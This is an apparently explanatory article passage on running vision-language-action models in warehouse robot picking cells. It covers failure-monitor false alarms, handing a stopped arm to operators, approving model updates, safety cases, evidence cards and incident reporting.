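The vision-language models warned of up to 84 of 86 unsafe events, but at most 19 warnings came at a useful time. A warning counted as useful if it left the robot enough time to brake, with no more than five seconds to spare. Once a situation was unsafe, the models recognised it in no more than 1.06% of images. These models were fairly small and not trained for the job, so newer ones may do better. Speed is also a problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that Robometer, a vision-language model built to judge robots'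 progress, took 550 milliseconds per check, compared with 0.026 milliseconds for their own monitor.

### What 5% false alarms means on a shift

Suppose a cell makes 300 picks an hour and 1% of them fail. A monitor that catches 90% of failures, with false alarms on 5% of good picks, produces

3 × 0.90 = 2.7 real alarms and 297 × 0.05 = 14.9 false ones,

or about 18 alarms an hour, of which fewer than three are real. An alarm comes every three and a half minutes, and about 85% are false. If each stops the arm for 30 seconds, the cell loses nearly nine minutes an hour. Someone who looks after four such cells gets 70 alarms an hour and needs 35 minutes to deal with them.

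Operators who keep checking alarms and finding nothing wrong tend to respond more slowly or dismiss alarms without looking. If a monitor detects 90% of real problems and the operator wrongly dismisses one in five of those alarms, only 72% of the problems get a response.

Published tests can understate the share of alarms that are false because they often contain as many failures as successes. In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, half the runs failed, so with 64% detection and 5% false alarms, 93% of alarms would be real. In a cell where 1% of picks fail, only 11% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

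Raising the threshold reduces stoppages but misses more failures. The detection rates in this example are illustrative:

| Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms per hour | Share that are real | Missed failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 17.6 | 15% | 0.3 |
| 70% | 1% | 5.1 | 41% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.1 | 72% | 1.5 |

The right threshold depends on what a missed failure costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derive the false-alarm rate at which a monitor stops being worthwhile. In simplified form, it is

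f* = p / (1 − p) × d × S / C,

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures caught, S is the time saved by catching one, and C is the time lost to a false alarm. With 1% failures, 90% detection and 20 seconds lost per false alarm, a monitor that prevents three-minute jams can afford false alarms on 8.2% of good picks. If catching a failure saves only 20 seconds, the limit is 0.9%.

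In simulations with π₀.₅ and OpenVLA-OFT, even with a detector that recognised every failure immediately, only 2.0% to 3.3% false alarms were acceptable if each alarm led to a full reset. None of the real monitors did better than never intervening. But every failure in these simulations was a robot running out of time, and there was no penalty for broken goods, so a site that picks glass bottles could accept more false alarms.

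An alarm could also trigger a second check before anyone calls the operator. The arm would pause while the check examines a new image. If the check dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, the operator gets about four calls an hour instead of 18, provided the check doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor.

### Handing the robot over to a person

The robot must first reach a state in which it can wait. An arm near a person should normally stop, unless it is trapping their hand. An arm holding a bottle should keep its grip, but it can do so only while the suction lasts. An arm inside a shelf may need to retreat so that the mobile robot can take the shelf away, but the arm could pull out other items as it retreats.

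No single response suits every failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a fixed routine that freezes the arm, puts down anything it seems to be holding, and withdraws. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a point from which the robot would have succeeded at least half the time by continuing. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use the routine. In other settings, the routine reduced the chance of success.

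A remote operator may be responsible for several buildings and won't have seen the pick go wrong. The screen should show the ordered item beside its reference photo, the last ten seconds of video from every camera, what the gripper is holding, whether the scanner detects anyone, and recent failures in the same cell. It should also give the reason for any alarm. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor for π₀.₅ that reads internal features linked to 31 named concepts, which could help explain an alarm.

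The remote operator can cancel a pick or send the item to a manual station. After a protective stop, however, someone at the cell must confirm that nobody is inside before resetting it, because the cameras may not show a technician crouching behind the conveyor. Once the system has called a person, neither the VLA nor the monitor should be able to restart the arm.

The log should contain the images, the instruction, the action chunks, the monitor's score and threshold, and the version of every program and model. It should also record who restarted the robot, what they changed and how long it took. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando recommends taking such records from the machine's time-stamped data where possible instead of from labels that people add later. Ando also warns that a robot with few reported failures may depend on a trained engineer who keeps restarting it.

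Restarting without a diagnosis is risky because the cause may still be there. Suppose a healthy cell fails on 1% of picks, and a cell with a displaced camera fails on 20%. If the camera is displaced 1% of the time, a single failure raises the probability of a displaced camera to about 17%:

0.01 × 0.20 / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.17.

After two failures in a row, the same calculation gives 80%. A site could therefore let an operator restart the arm after one failure with an obvious cause, such as a torn box, but require a camera and gripper check if a second failure soon follows. An operator who presses "resume" every time may keep a faulty cell running all night, while each failure looks isolated in the log.

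### Approving a new version of the model

A retrained model can lose old skills while it learns new ones, because training changes the same parameters that produced the old behaviour. Chen, Hou and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on mirrored scenes. Ando points out that an update can also change the timing of movements, the number of false stops and the workload of staff. A new prompt, site map or list of skills can have the same effects, so these need approval too.

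Monitors may stop working properly after an update, even if the new model is better. The progress probe reads numbers whose meaning can change when the model's parameters change. The probe's schedule can also become wrong. If successful picks now take 15 seconds instead of 12, a normal pick will be 20 percentage points behind the old schedule at 12 seconds, which could set off false alarms. Darwish and colleagues calibrated the same monitor separately for four VLAs and got threshold settings from 1.79 to 2.83, so a setting that suits one model may be wrong for another.

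No published trial seems to have tested a complete update procedure for a warehouse VLA. A reasonable one would have five steps.

1. **Run a frozen regression set.** This is a fixed collection of scenes and requests that every version has to pass. It should include past failures, and the supplier must not train on it. The site sets a pass mark for each product group, because an overall improvement can hide a loss. A model that rises from 950 to 960 successes in 1,000 scenes may still have dropped from 50 out of 50 to 40 with bottles.
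2. **Run the new model alongside the old one, without control.** Both receive the same images, but only the old one moves the arm. This reveals crashes, delays and cases in which the new model would go for a different item. It can't measure the new model's success rate, because its movements never happen and the next image shows the result of the old model's action.
3. **Recalibrate the monitors.** Engineers can retrain the progress probe by passing old demonstrations through the new model. *SAFE* needs new successful and failed runs, so a person must supervise the arm while it produces them. A false-alarm target of 0.5% requires at least 199 successful runs, or about 40 minutes of picking. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of failures takes 29 failures in a row, all caught. At three failures an hour, that is about ten hours.
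4. **Release the new version in one cell.** Someone stays nearby, and the site decides beforehand which results will end the trial. If the failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, an eight-hour shift should produce about 48 failures instead of 24, which is easy to see. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% means about five instead of two, so the site would need many more shifts to detect it.
5. **Keep a tested way back.** The site should store the old model together with its monitor thresholds and camera settings, and practise restoring them before the release. If a new gripper arrives with the new model, restoring the old software alone may not be enough.

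The regression set should include requests beyond the ones workers usually make. Darwish and colleagues generated test instructions by combining actions, objects and destinations. Covering every combination would have taken 234 instructions, but 90 covered every pair, such as each object with each destination. After removing three trained tasks, they tested the other 87 on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π₀.₅ in simulation.

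A language model classified 24 of the 87 instructions as feasible, and none of the four VLAs completed any of them. All four had succeeded on all ten original tasks, and they still succeeded 48% to 92% of the time when the team only reworded those tasks. OpenVLA carried out or attempted a trained task in 43 of the 87 runs. In 13 runs it created a hazard that nobody had asked for, such as tipping over a wine bottle or leaving a stove on.

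A warehouse can build the same kind of test suite from its own data. Five actions, 20 products and ten destinations make 1,000 combinations, but about 200 tests may cover every pair of values. The site would still need separate tests for mistakes that appear only when three things coincide, such as a particular action, product and destination.

### Putting the results into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each claim needs its own evidence and a list of changes that would make that evidence out of date:

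| Claim | Evidence | Changes that require new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before it can reach a person | Measured stopping distance, safety-rated scanner and speed limit | Heavier goods, a longer tool, a new layout |
| At least 99.9% of picks put the right item in the tote | Test picks and barcode scans | A new model, new kinds of product |
| An operator deals with a stopped arm within five minutes | Alarm logs from the limited release | More cells per operator, a lower alarm threshold |
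| The site can restore the old version within 15 minutes | A timed trial | New cameras, a new gripper |

The monitor's results support the claims about picks and operators, but not the claim about people. The evidence for that claim can remain valid after a model update because the required distance doesn't depend on the model. This doesn't settle whether the update legally counts as a substantial modification.

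Ando proposes a deployment-evidence card to summarise such evidence. The proposal is meant for research papers, but a supplier could complete a similar card for each version of a cell. A card for an imaginary cell might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success without intervention | 99.2% of 6,000 picks |
| Time per pick | Half within 11 seconds, 95% within 19 |
| Interventions | 48 in 20 hours, 70 seconds each on average |
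| Setup | Four days, three calibration attempts |
| Monitor and fallback | Progress probe, then retreat and call an operator |
| Regression tests | 18 of 20 product groups passed |
| Restoring the old version | Worked in three of three trials |
| Excluded conditions | Clear film, glass, people inside the fence |
| Not measured | Cyberattacks, performance at a second site |

The last row may be the most useful, because it keeps a buyer from assuming that everything the card leaves out has been tested. Ando also argues against averaging the results into one score. Safety, security, accountability, updates and the limits of the site each have to meet a minimum, so a high success rate can't make up for a failed rollback. In the example, the site should have people handle the two product groups that failed.

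The proposal sets no universal minimum values, and nobody has yet shown on a large scale that robots with better cards have fewer failures. The card only records evidence, so the safety case must still justify accepting 48 interventions in 20 hours and specify who will be available to handle them.

### Which incidents operators have to report

The legal duty to report usually depends on whether someone was hurt. US employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an inpatient hospital admission within 24 hours. EU law requires employers to list accidents that leave a worker unfit for more than three working days, and to report accidents under national rules. These rules generally don't require a report to the authorities if an arm drops a 2 kg bottle next to someone without hurting them. The EU's planned reporting duty for high-risk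 AI in machinery would probably not change this for most picking cells.

Whether a near miss is reported depends on the site's own rules and its contract with the supplier. Suppose 200 robot cells use the same model and each has a similar near miss once every two years. A site with two cells sees one a year and may put it down to bad luck, while the supplier could see 100 a year if every site reported them. The contract should require sites to report near misses to the supplier, and the supplier to warn the other sites.

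Ando calls for a standard format for incident records, and notes that they may contain personal data, floor plans and details of customers' processes. A site can blur faces and remove order numbers before sharing a record. It should leave in the model version, the monitor's threshold and the type of gripper, because other sites need these to tell whether they run the same combination.
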